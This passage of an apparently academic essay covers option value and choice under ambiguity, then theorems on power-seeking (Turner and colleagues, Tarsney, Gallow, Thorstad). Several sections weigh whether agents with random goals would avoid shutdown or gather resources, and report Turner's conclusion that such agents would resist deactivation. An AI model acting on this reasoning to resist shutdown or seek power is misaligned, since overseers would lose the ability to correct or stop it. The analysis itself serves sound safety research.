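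Such a person may like a menu of fish and steak better than fish alone and better than steak alone. That would make no sense for someone who already knew what they would order, because the other dish would add nothing. Kreps proved that, given one further condition, the person behaves as if unsure of their own future tastes. The condition is that if adding some dishes to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer version of that menu doesn't either. The value of a menu M is then:

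V(M) = sum over s of (max over x in M of u(x, s))

Here s is a mood the person might be in, and u(x, s) is how much they would enjoy dish x in that mood. Suppose fish scores 9 in the first mood and 4 in the second, while steak scores 3 and 10. Either dish alone is worth 13, but having both available is worth 9 + 10 = 19, because the person can choose fish in the first mood and steak in the second.

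The formula contains no probabilities. Doubling the likelihood of one mood and halving all the scores in that mood would leave V unchanged, so the person's choices of menu don't reveal the odds they have in mind. A person can therefore have an orderly preference for flexibility without stating odds. The theorem describes one person's preferences, though, and whether most possible goals favour larger menus is a separate mathematical question.

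*Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) connects the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive. Its application is to holding money, since cash usually earns less than other assets but can quickly be exchanged for them when news arrives. The survey of demand shows the same relation. If the survey is right 56% of the time, being able to wait for it adds nothing. At 75% it adds 17.5, and at 100% it adds 40. The company is equally uncertain about demand today in all three cases, so paying for flexibility is justified only if the company also expects to become less uncertain.

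The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to do worse by collecting free information before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the argument back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Suppose an agent is going to see some result e and then choose an act a. If it decided to ignore the result and stick to one act, its expected utility, averaged over all the results, would be the same as if it had never looked. If it instead picks the best act for each result, it does at least as well every time. So:

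sum over e of p(e) × (max over a of EU(a given e)) ≥ max over a of EU(a)

The left side is larger only if some result would change what the agent does, which explains why the unreliable survey was worthless.

The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way, that looking costs nothing, and that looking doesn't affect whether the acts succeed. These assumptions can fail. A company's survey might alert a competitor, and reading the last page of a detective novel gives free information but spoils the book. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post about the proof's presuppositions, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

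When the assumptions hold, an expected-utility maximiser never accepts a loss to avoid information. It also has no reason to accept a loss to remove an option, because it can leave the option unused.

### The same plant without agreed odds

Now suppose the company knows only that the probability of strong demand is between 0.2 and 0.8, and it judges each plan by its expected value at the worst probability in that range. That probability is 0.2 both for building now and for waiting. Building now is worth 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 20 − 100 = −44, so the company would rather do nothing, which is worth 0. Waiting to learn is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the company will pay at most 20 to wait, half as much as the company with even odds. If the delay costs 30, the company with even odds waits and the cautious one never builds the plant.

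Caution can also raise the price a company would pay for the option to wait. Let p be the lowest probability of strong demand that the company takes seriously. If p is below 4/9, building now is worse than doing nothing, and the option to wait is worth 100p. Above 4/9, building now is worth 180p − 80, and the option to wait adds 80 − 80p. A company that put the probability between 0.45 and 0.55 would therefore pay up to 44, compared with 40 if it put the probability at exactly 0.5. The cautious company pays less only because its range extends below 0.4.

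Other rules give more extreme answers.

| How the company judges | Never build | Build now | Wait, if delay is free | Most it will pay to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, even odds | 0 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Worst expected value, odds from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | −44 | 20 | 20 |
| Maximin over outcomes | 0 | −80 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret (largest regret, so lower is better) | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

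A maximin company will pay nothing to wait, because never building guarantees 0 and waiting cannot improve on that if demand is weak. A company that minimises regret will pay up to 80. If it waits at a cost of d, its regret is d whether demand is strong or weak, whereas building now risks a regret of 80 and never building risks 100. All four companies face the same plant and the same chance to learn, but the most they will pay to wait ranges from nothing to 80.

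### Paying to lose an option

Ellsberg's best-known example is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a ticket pays 100 if it names the ball's color. People typically prefer a ticket on red to one on black, but prefer a ticket on black or yellow to one on red or yellow. No single set of odds fits both choices, because preferring red to black means that red seems more likely, and adding yellow to both tickets should not reverse that order.

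An agent that judges each ticket by its worst possible odds makes these choices. Red wins one time in three, so a ticket on red is worth 33. The urn might contain no black balls, so a ticket on black is worth 0. Black and yellow together make up two-thirds of the balls whatever the mix, so a ticket on black or yellow is worth 67. A ticket on red or yellow is worth 33 because the urn might contain no yellow balls.

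Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, analyses the choice when it is spread over time. Suppose that if the ball is yellow, the agent wins 100 at once. If it isn't, the agent learns this and then picks red or black. At the start, planning to pick black amounts to holding a ticket on black or yellow, worth 67, and planning to pick red amounts to holding one on red or yellow, worth 33. So the agent plans to pick black.

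Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. That leaves 30 red balls and anywhere from 0 to 60 black ones, so the chance of red is between one-third and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and two-thirds. Red's worst-case value is 33 and black's is 0, so the agent switches to red, even though its plan had already allowed for this news.

An agent that foresees this knows it will end up picking red, so it values the whole game at 33, even though sticking to black would be worth 67. It would pay up to 33 to have red removed from the choices in advance. Siniscalchi also gives the agent a safe alternative, which on this scale pays 100 if the ball is yellow and 50 otherwise. The agent takes it because it is worth 50 at the worst odds, even though playing the game and sticking to black would be worth 67.

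This agent violates Kreps's condition, because it ranks a menu of red and black below a menu of black alone. It can also refuse free information. Suppose it must bet on red or black, and either bet also wins if the ball is yellow. Before betting, it can hear whether the ball is yellow. If it doesn't listen, it picks black, which it values at 67. If it listens, it will pick red, which it values at only 33 beforehand. So it would pay up to 33 not to hear. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay to avoid this information, whatever probabilities it assigned.

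### Whether the inconsistency is irrational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, treat such results as a reason to reject the theory. They argue that if Ellsberg's choices are rational, then so are aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would call absurd.

A dealer could also exploit an agent of this kind if it didn't look ahead. Suppose the agent owns a ticket on red or yellow, which it values at 33. The dealer offers to swap it for a ticket on black or yellow for a fee of 30, and the agent agrees, because 67 − 30 is more than 33. If the ball is yellow, either ticket wins 100, so the agent has lost 30 by swapping. If the ball isn't yellow, the dealer says so and offers to swap back for another 30. The agent now values red at 33 and black at 0, so it agrees, and ends up with its original ticket and 60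 less money. The dealer takes no risk and doesn't need to know what is in the urn.

An agent that looked ahead would refuse the first swap, so the dealer could not take its money this way. But it would still either pay someone to hold it to its plan or accept a worse option, as it did when it took the safe bet.

Siniscalchi replied to the two critics in a comment, *Two out of three ain't bad*. He argues that a theory of choice under ambiguity can fully have only two of these three features:

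- it allows any attitude to ambiguity
- at each point, the agent's choice depends only on what can still happen
- the agent is always willing to carry out the plan it judged best at the start

Expected-utility maximisers meet the last two conditions because they don't react to ambiguity. Different repairs to the theory weaken different features.

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have the agent plan once and keep to the plan. After hearing that the ball isn't yellow, it still picks black, because black was part of the best plan. This prevents the dealer's trick. The drawback is that choices now depend on prizes the agent can no longer win. Had yellow paid nothing, the best plan at the start would have been to pick red, so two agents facing the same remaining balls and prizes may choose differently because of what yellow would have paid. Siniscalchi shares some of the critics'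 misgivings about this.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the sets of odds an agent may hold, which Siniscalchi describes as the most popular approach in applications. Their condition requires the agent to combine every chance of yellow it considers possible with every chance of red it would consider possible after hearing "not yellow". For the urn, one such combination is that there are no yellow balls and all the others are red. The worst case for a ticket on black or yellow then falls to 0, while a ticket on red or yellow is still worth 33. The agent plans to pick red and does so. It is consistent, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices, and it treats an urn with 90 red balls as possible when it knows there are 30. That seems a serious drawback, because the known facts are the reason people choose as they do.

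Siniscalchi's own approach keeps the odds and drops the requirement that agents always want to follow their original plans. The agent foresees its later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow, an idea the economist Robert Strotz introduced in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. Siniscalchi shows that the agent's present preferences among decision problems are enough to describe it fully, without treating it as several selves playing against each other.

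On this account, refusing information is a trade-off. The information has positive value, because an agent that could commit to a plan would lose nothing by hearing it. But without a way to commit, hearing it also means losing control over the later choice, and that loss may be larger. Siniscalchi denies that any principle of rationality requires people to be embarrassed by this. He thinks critics who call people irrational for preferences they have reflected on and still hold are expressing their own taste in theories. He does reject failing to look ahead, since it can leave an agent with an option that is worse in every case.

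Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions whether the conflict is as deep as both sides assume. He argues that theorists should test consistency over time against the contingencies the decision maker has in mind when planning, not ones they supply themselves. On his analysis, people who dislike ambiguity turn down information only when accepting it would compromise other information they had expected to receive.

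Experiments show that people differ in whether they keep to their plans. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, asked people to choose before and after a signal about a version of Ellsberg's urn. Most of those who were neutral towards ambiguity both kept to their plans and based their choices on what could still happen. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* rejected standard updating of probabilities for more than half of its participants. It sorted those who did not fit the expected-utility model into people who keep to a plan, people who foresee their own changes of mind and people who change their minds without foreseeing it. These experiments describe how people behave, and don't settle which view of rationality is right.

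The dispute affects how planners should write an adaptive plan. A town that judges its options by the worst odds may agree today to raise its wall when the sea reaches a certain mark, then prefer something else once that happens, even though the plan anticipated it. Writing the trigger into law would hold the town to the plan, but it would also prevent the town from responding to news that nobody had planned for. Whether the town should bind itself depends on whether it has more reason to fear abandoning the plan or being unable to respond to such news. An expected-utility maximiser with the same plan would never need a law to control its own later choices, though it might want one to control its successors.

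### What flexibility costs in practice

The simplest drawback of keeping an option open is that the benefits arrive later or shrink. In the plant example, suppose waiting multiplies both possible yields by k. Waiting is then worth 100k − 50, which exceeds 10 only if k is above 0.6. The company should therefore wait if delay reduces the yield by less than 40%, and build now if competitors would take more than that. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether, and that reversibility is a matter of degree. Some decisions that look permanent turn out to be fairly easy to undo, so there is less reason to wait before making them.

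Instead of waiting, planners can often build flexibility into the project. In engineering options analysis, they value a design with and without a flexible feature across the same futures, then compare the difference with what the feature costs. Richard de Neufville, an engineer at MIT, and several co-authors describe the method in two chapters of Marchau and colleagues' handbook.

Suppose wide foundations add 10 to the cost of a small sea wall (the costs here are invented). Raising the wall later costs 30 if the foundations are wide and 80 if the town has to start again, so wide foundations save 50 if the town raises the wall. If the probability of that is p, the expected saving is 50p, and the town should pay for wide foundations if p is above 0.2.

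This overstates the case for the foundations, because the town pays for them now and saves money only later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a saving 23 years away counts for about half as much, so the foundations are worth buying only if p is above 0.4. Keeping the option open also means paying to inspect the foundations and keep the land behind the wall clear of houses. If this costs 0.5 a year for 23 years, it adds about 8 in today's money and raises the threshold to 0.7, compared with 0.2 if discounting and upkeep are ignored. And if a later council forgets why the land is empty and sells it, the town will have paid for an option it can no longer use.

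Caution can also raise the price an agent will pay for an option, as it does with the foundations. Suppose, ignoring discounting and upkeep, that the town knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.6. If it judges by the worst odds, it assumes 0.6 and will pay up to 30 for the foundations. If it used the midpoint, 0.35, it would pay only 17.5. With the plant, judging by the worst odds halved the price, because the company uses its option to build when things go well, and a pessimist gives little weight to that. The town uses its foundations when the sea rises, which is what a pessimist expects. An agent that judges by the worst odds will therefore tend to pay more than others for protection against losses and less for the chance to expand.

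## Theorems on whether most goals favour having more options

A town that pays for wide foundations knows what it wants them for, and Kreps's theorem likewise describes the preferences of one person. A claim that capable agents in general will want more options also has to cover agents whose goals nobody knows. Several researchers have tried to prove such a claim, but their results are narrower.

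### Predicting choices without knowing the goal

The method is to list every goal an agent might have, work out the best choice for each one, and count how often a particular choice is best. If keeping its options open is best for the agent under three-quarters of the goals, an observer who knows nothing else about the agent has some reason to expect it to do so.

Counting goals requires a rule for weighting them. The usual rule is symmetry, which gives a goal that ranks apples above pears the same weight as the same goal with apples and pears swapped. This applies the principle of insufficient reason to goals instead of sea levels, so the count may depend on how one lists the outcomes.

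In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. The first is that things like resources and technology would be useful to an agent that had them, and the second is that the agent would be rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Only the second claim predicts behaviour, and whether it holds depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risks, and what else the agent could do.

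### Power as the best value an agent can expect

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents in Markov decision processes. These are the standard model for reinforcement learning, in which programmers train a system by rewarding it. A Markov decision process has a finite list of states, and the agent's actions move it between them, sometimes partly by chance. Each state carries a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The researchers examine the best behaviour under every possible assignment of rewards to states.

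They define the power of a state as the best value the agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent starting in s can collect, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, which keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

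In a simplified version of their case study, a robot stands in a hallway. It can enter a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or go into one of two rooms. It can stay in a room or cross to the other one, but it cannot return to the hallway. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. After shutdown the robot collects the same reward forever, so the power of that state is the average of one draw, 1/2. From either room, the robot can settle in the room with the higher reward, so each room's power is the average of the better of two draws, 2/3. From the hallway it can settle in the best of three places, so the hallway's power is 3/4.

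Going into a room therefore preserves more power than shutting down. It is also the best choice for two-thirds of the reward functions, because each of the three places is equally likely to have the highest reward.

The theorems do not rely on these random draws. Turner and colleagues take any reward function at all and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. The reassignments then "vote" on which of two states has more power. If the options at one state include a copy of the options at the other, the state with more options never loses:

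number of reassignments that give it more power ≥ number that give it less

The proof swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and one of the rooms. The swap turns every reward function under which shutdown has more power than that room into one under which it has less, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Shutdown therefore has more power than the room under at most half of the reward functions. By similar reasoning, choosing the larger set of options is optimal at least as often as choosing the smaller set, provided that the agent cannot take one path and then return to take the other.

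This proviso recalls Arrow and Fisher's wild land, where waiting had value because nobody could undo the development. If an agent can move back and forth between two states in a single step, their powers differ by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. But a robot in a room with a vase tends to do better by not breaking the vase at once, because it can break it later but cannot mend it.

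Exact copies of a set of options are rare in complicated environments. For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the researchers proved a result that is easier to apply because it compares only where the agent could end up. In Pac-Man, a ghost that catches the player ends the game in one final state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, even though most of them are very different from the game's actual scoring.

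Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture, without proof, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They say their results do not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

The theorems have other limits, some of which the researchers point out. The action that leads to more power is not always optimal for more reward functions. In one of their environments, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of the reward functions. North gives access to every lasting outcome that north-east does, and more, but for most reward functions it is a detour. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few that gain a lot from going north can raise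 it, even though most gain nothing.

The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. A person could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that they have the power to win. The researchers describe a fork where the left path leads to two places that are easy to find and the right path leads to three, two of which can each be reached only by choosing one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that explores at random will probably find only one place on the right, so the left path offers it more usable options, although the right path has more power under the definition. For planners under deep uncertainty, the usable options seem to be the ones that matter, because planners can't use options they don't know about.

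### Choosers that do not maximise anything

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. It reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes: the ghost, a cherry and an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and a player who maximises utility runs into the ghost only in the two assignments where the ghost is worth 10.

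The table below extends their example to three other kinds of chooser and shows the chance that each avoids the ghost. The minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5. The noisy chooser picks the best outcome 60% of the time, the middle one 30% and the worst 10%.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer | Noisy chooser |
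|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the six orders, all four players stay alive two-thirds of the time, even the one who tries to do as badly as possible. Each player's rule depends only on the utilities, not the names of the outcomes, and each outcome is best, middle and worst equally often over the six orders. Each outcome therefore comes up a third of the time, and two of the three involve staying alive.

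Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from death to survival if, whenever its settings lead it to choose death, swapping some of the utilities would lead it to choose survival. If every such setting has n distinct swaps that do this, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. Here n is 2, one for each fruit. With thousands of ways to stay alive, the ratio could be thousands to one. Turner's earlier paper left open whether more symmetries in an environment make the tendency stronger, and this result answers that question. The theorem does not cover a procedure that runs into the ghost whatever its settings, because that procedure is not retargetable.

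The researchers need this generality because nobody can calculate what a large training run will produce. They apply the idea to the training process itself, asking how often the different reward functions a programmer could supply would produce a system that keeps its options open. They speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, since people want methods they can direct at many tasks.

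The same count applies to outcomes that have nothing to do with death, since four of the six orders also lead a maximiser away from the cherry. In Montezuma's Revenge, another video game that Turner and Tadepalli analyse, the player has five possible first actions, and most reward settings favour doing something other than moving down. That does not make jumping a form of power-seeking. Shutdown differs from the cherry only in that it permanently rules out everything else. The theorem therefore bears on power only when the larger set consists of things the agent can still do later, and not when it is just a longer list of outcomes.

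### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Earlier theorems make strong assumptions about the agent's environment. One, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, assumes a world divided into regions, with the agent allocating resources among them under fixed rules. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a result that needs fewer assumptions. He models the agent's situation as a decision tree with choice points, chance points and a finite number of final outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. A position confers more power if it lets the agent choose from a larger set of lotteries.

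Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn at random. The draw need only treat all outcomes alike, exclude no set of utilities in advance, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes. Tarsney then compares positions in four ways.

| How the stronger position compares with the weaker one | Which one a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones | The stronger, more often than not |
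| Interiority: it offers all the same lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | The stronger, with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion: inclusion holds after someone relabels the outcomes | The stronger, at least as often |
| Permuted interiority: interiority holds after someone relabels the outcomes | The stronger, more often than not |

The simplest case is inclusion, where one option offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones. An agent can always ignore the extra lotteries, so it never does worse by having them, and for some utilities one of them is the best. Suppose one corridor leads to rooms a and b, and a second leads to a, b and c. If c is the agent's favourite, which happens a third of the time, it takes the second corridor. Otherwise it is indifferent between the corridors and tosses a coin. It therefore takes the second corridor two-thirds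 of the time.

Under interiority, an agent in the stronger position can take any lottery available from the weaker one and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, it therefore strictly prefers the stronger position and will accept a small risk of failure to reach it. An agent that values the stronger position at 0.9, the weaker one at 0.8 and failure at 0 would accept up to a one-in-nine risk of failure.

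Relabelling makes more positions comparable but weakens the prediction. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped, the lower branch contains the upper branch's option plus another. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 goes up and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down, so the agent is equally likely to go up or down.

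These results cover several items on Bostrom's list. Survival is at least as good as death, because a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery either, because the agent can ignore what it learns. This is another form of Good's theorem. Tarsney is more cautious about money and energy, because the claim that they help with any end is an idealisation.

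He also accepts that inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly, because most choices give something up. The town's wide foundations, for example, cost 10 more than ordinary ones, so a town that builds them can no longer end up with a small wall and an extra 10 in the bank. The theorems apply most directly to options that can be gained without giving anything up.

One might hope for a single score that ranks every position by power. Tarsney proves that no such score can predict what random agents do. Consider two positions, each with three possible outcomes:

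- The veto position lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other two with a chance of 1/2 each.
- The boost position lets the agent raise one outcome to a chance of 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each.

An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes and hates the third values the veto at 1 and the boost at 4/5. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the others values the veto at 1/2 and the boost at 3/5. Even under all of Tarsney's conditions, random draws can produce almost entirely agents of the first type or almost entirely agents of the second. No single ranking of the veto and the boost, including a tie, is right for both types.

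One natural score he mentions is the average, over all sets of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give to each set. With the empty and full sets left out, the average is 0.75 for the veto and 0.70 for the boost, so the score wrongly predicts that agents who are hard to please will choose the veto.

The decision rules disagreed about the sea wall in a similar way. Someone who mainly fears the worst outcome wants to be protected from it, while someone who mainly hopes for the best outcome wants to be able to reach it, and there is no neutral measure of which of them has more power. Tarsney notes that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent.

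### Which tendencies survive random desires

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar setup. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a random number to how much she wants each way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer option A to option B as B to A, however the options differ. So if her only choice is between staying on and shutting down, with nothing to decide afterwards, she is equally likely to prefer either.

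A bias appears when there are three or more options. If Sia's desires also follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the spread of her expected utility for an act is proportional to:

square root of (sum over W of P(W)²)

Sia is Gallow's example of an agent whose desires are chosen at random. How widely an act's value to her varies depends on the square root of the sum of P(W)² over all worlds, where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds, and 0.5 for an act that could lead equally to any of four. Averaging over many worlds keeps an act's value near the middle, which makes the act less likely to be the best of several. If Sia chooses between two certain acts and one that could lead equally to any of four worlds, she picks each certain act about 36% of the time and the uncertain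 one 28% of the time. Gallow also proves a minimum probability for each act, which is 25% with three acts, 12.5% with four, and half as much again with each further act.

Sia is therefore biased towards leaving less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Improving her own mind may leave more to chance, since she can't know what she would choose afterwards. If she is very disruptive, staying alive may also leave more to chance than dying.

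Sia is also biased towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose a game offers five prizes, one each day, and she can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. She takes the first prize only if it is her favourite, so she waits four times out of five. This holds whether she picks a complete plan and sticks to it or predicts her own later choices and works backwards from them. Those two kinds of agent can differ in other cases, as they did with Ellsberg's urn.

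But a bias towards more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing opens up many more plans than stopping does, so a randomly generated Sia who sticks to her plan is much more likely to play than to stop.

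Gallow finds support for only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present desires. If Sia changes her desires so that she will later choose a over b, she can no longer pick b. In the three relevant worlds, she changes her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets a, or keeps them and gets b. Keeping her desires can lead to two of these worlds, so she keeps them two times out of three.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that a living agent can reproduce the effects of its own death by doing nothing. Gallow allows Sia to care whether it is dead or merely idle, so death becomes an outcome it cannot get while staying alive. Gallow's description is more general, but it gives a strong desire to be switched off as much weight as any other desire. An agent whose goals concern paperclips or cancer would value being idle and being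 off equally, so Tarsney's assumption seems a better fit for the agents people would actually build.

### When the chooser uses a robust rule

Tarsney and Gallow assume an agent that has probabilities and maximises expected utility, and Turner and colleagues assume one that behaves optimally. Planners under deep uncertainty often do neither. The steps that follow extend the theorems to robust rules and do not come from these papers.

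Let M be the set of models the planner takes seriously. A maximin planner judges a strategy x by its expected utility under the worst model, and judges a set of strategies X by the best guarantee it contains:

G(X) = max over x in X of (min over m in M of EU(x, m))

If a set of strategies Y contains every strategy in X, then its best guarantee, G(Y), is at least G(X). The strategy that gives the best guarantee in X is also in Y, and its worst case is the same there. So maximin never ranks a set of strategies below one of its subsets.

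The argument works only if the agent keeps to its plan and the set M stays the same when options are added. The agent with Ellsberg's urn did not keep to its plan, and it valued the menu of red and black at 33 when black alone was worth 67. Gallow mentions that having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition, and a planner who expects rivals to react that way is no longer using the same models to evaluate the smaller and larger sets of options.

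Minimax regret can fail the test even for a planner who keeps to the plan. Adding plan D to the sea-wall example raised the smallest achievable maximum regret from 25 to 40, so a town comparing the two menus by this number would pay to have plan D taken off the list. The problem disappears if the town measures regret against the same list of plans for both menus, because the number is then 40 with or without plan D.

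Never ranking the larger set lower is a weak property, since the agent may still be unwilling to pay for the extra options. The maximin company would pay nothing for the chance to wait. Extra strategies raise the guarantee only if one of them does better than the old guarantee under every model in M. Cash or spare generating capacity might do that, but an option that does well only in favourable models will not.

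A satisficer with a fixed requirement has even less reason to want more options. Suppose it accepts any strategy whose expected utility is at least c under every model. If X contains such a strategy, so does Y, and the satisficer is indifferent between them. If X contains none, the satisficer has a reason to look for more options, but only until it finds an acceptable strategy.

The satisficer in the Pac-Man table avoided the ghost two-thirds of the time, but only because it broke ties at random. If it instead chose the ghost whenever that outcome was good enough, it would run into the ghost in four of the six orders. A designer who wants a system to accept shutdown might therefore do more by specifying how it breaks ties than by changing its goals.

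Mogensen and Thorstad's robust satisficers, by contrast, want to meet the requirement under as many sets of odds as possible. More strategies can never hurt them, and may help until some plan meets the requirement under every set of odds. The town reached this point at a threshold of 50, where the large wall met the requirement whatever the odds, so no extra option could have helped.

Suppose Pac-Man must choose between being eaten by the ghost and surviving to get a fruit, without being able to choose which fruit. In one version of the game, a fair coin decides between the cherry and the apple. In another, nobody knows the odds, and he judges survival by the odds that are worst for him.

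| Utility of the ghost (two orders each) | Agent picks its fruit | Fair coin | Unknown odds, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ghost | Ghost | Ghost |
| 5 | Fruit | Tie | Ghost |
| 0 | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit |
| Share of orders in which it survives | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The tendency to survive disappears with the coin, as Gallow's result for choices between two options predicts, and reverses with unknown odds. The agent then takes the ghost because that outcome is predictable, whereas survival might lead to the worse fruit. This does not contradict the result about larger sets, because an agent that escapes can no longer choose the ghost. If it could escape and still return to the ghost later, maximin would never rank escaping lower.

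A robust rule makes an agent favour whichever situation it can be surer about. An agent that understands its present work well but has no idea what people will do with it after shutdown would therefore be biased towards continuing to operate, but a robust rule does not in general make an agent more inclined to preserve itself.

### What "most goals" implies about one agent

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even the best of these theorems fall well short of what a case for catastrophe needs. Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

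1. Certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeeded.

An agent weighs how useful something is for one goal against everything else it values. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

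A defender of the theorems can reply that their utilities already cover everything the agent cares about. If Thorstad hates robbery, the outcome of robbing the bank has low utility for him, and the theorems don't predict that he will do it. This is correct, but it means the theorems concern agents whose scruples are as random as their other desires. Tarsney makes a related point that, if one knows nothing about an agent, a built-in aversion to power is no more likely than a built-in attraction to it. Allowing for such preferences makes his predictions less certain, but agents might still lean towards power overall.

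The step from the second claim to the third is harder to defend, because the theorems mainly show which choice most goals favour, not how much an agent would give up for more options. In the robot example, the best of n independent rewards averages n/(n + 1). The third option therefore adds 0.083 to the average, the tenth adds 0.009, and the 100th adds 0.0001, so an agent with these goals would soon have little reason to take anything from others.

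This assumes that rewards are spread evenly. Suppose instead that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The hundredth option then adds almost exactly as much as the first, and further options keep adding value until there are about a million. Whether an agent wants a few more options or nearly all of them therefore depends on how rare the outcomes it values are, which the theorems don't specify, by design.

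Another objection is that the agents people build do not have randomly chosen goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count weights every reassignment of rewards equally, although some are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Turner and Tadepalli add that a system trained on a reward does not necessarily pursue that reward. So a result about most possible reward functions may be weak evidence about the one system that a company deploys.

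Training does not choose goals at random, and this could make agents either more or less inclined to seek power. Thorstad describes a system that researchers trained to open chests with keys, but that learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He uses the case to argue that such errors mostly occur in very simple systems. But the system had learned to value a means as an end, and if training often did this, it would produce agents that want resources more than agents with random goals do.

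Tarsney gives what is probably the best answer to the objection. He argues that if agents lean towards power by default, and developers cannot easily tell before deployment whether training has removed the tendency, then even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has it would be more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that the goals of real systems are random, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. On his account, the theorems are relevant when developers know little about a system's goals, and become less relevant as they learn more.

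The result also depends on how one lists the outcomes. Suppose the robot in the hallway can choose one of four colours for a lamp as it shuts down. If each colour counts as a separate outcome, there are four shutdown states and two rooms, so most reward functions now favour shutting down. If the robot can also choose the lamp's colour in either room, there are eight outcomes for staying on and four for shutting down, which restores the original ratio of two to one. This holds when a running agent can do everything a stopped one can, but not if only the engineers who shut the robot down can switch on the lamp, because shutting down then leads to outcomes that the robot cannot bring about while it is running.

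## From spare capacity to control over others: the arguments

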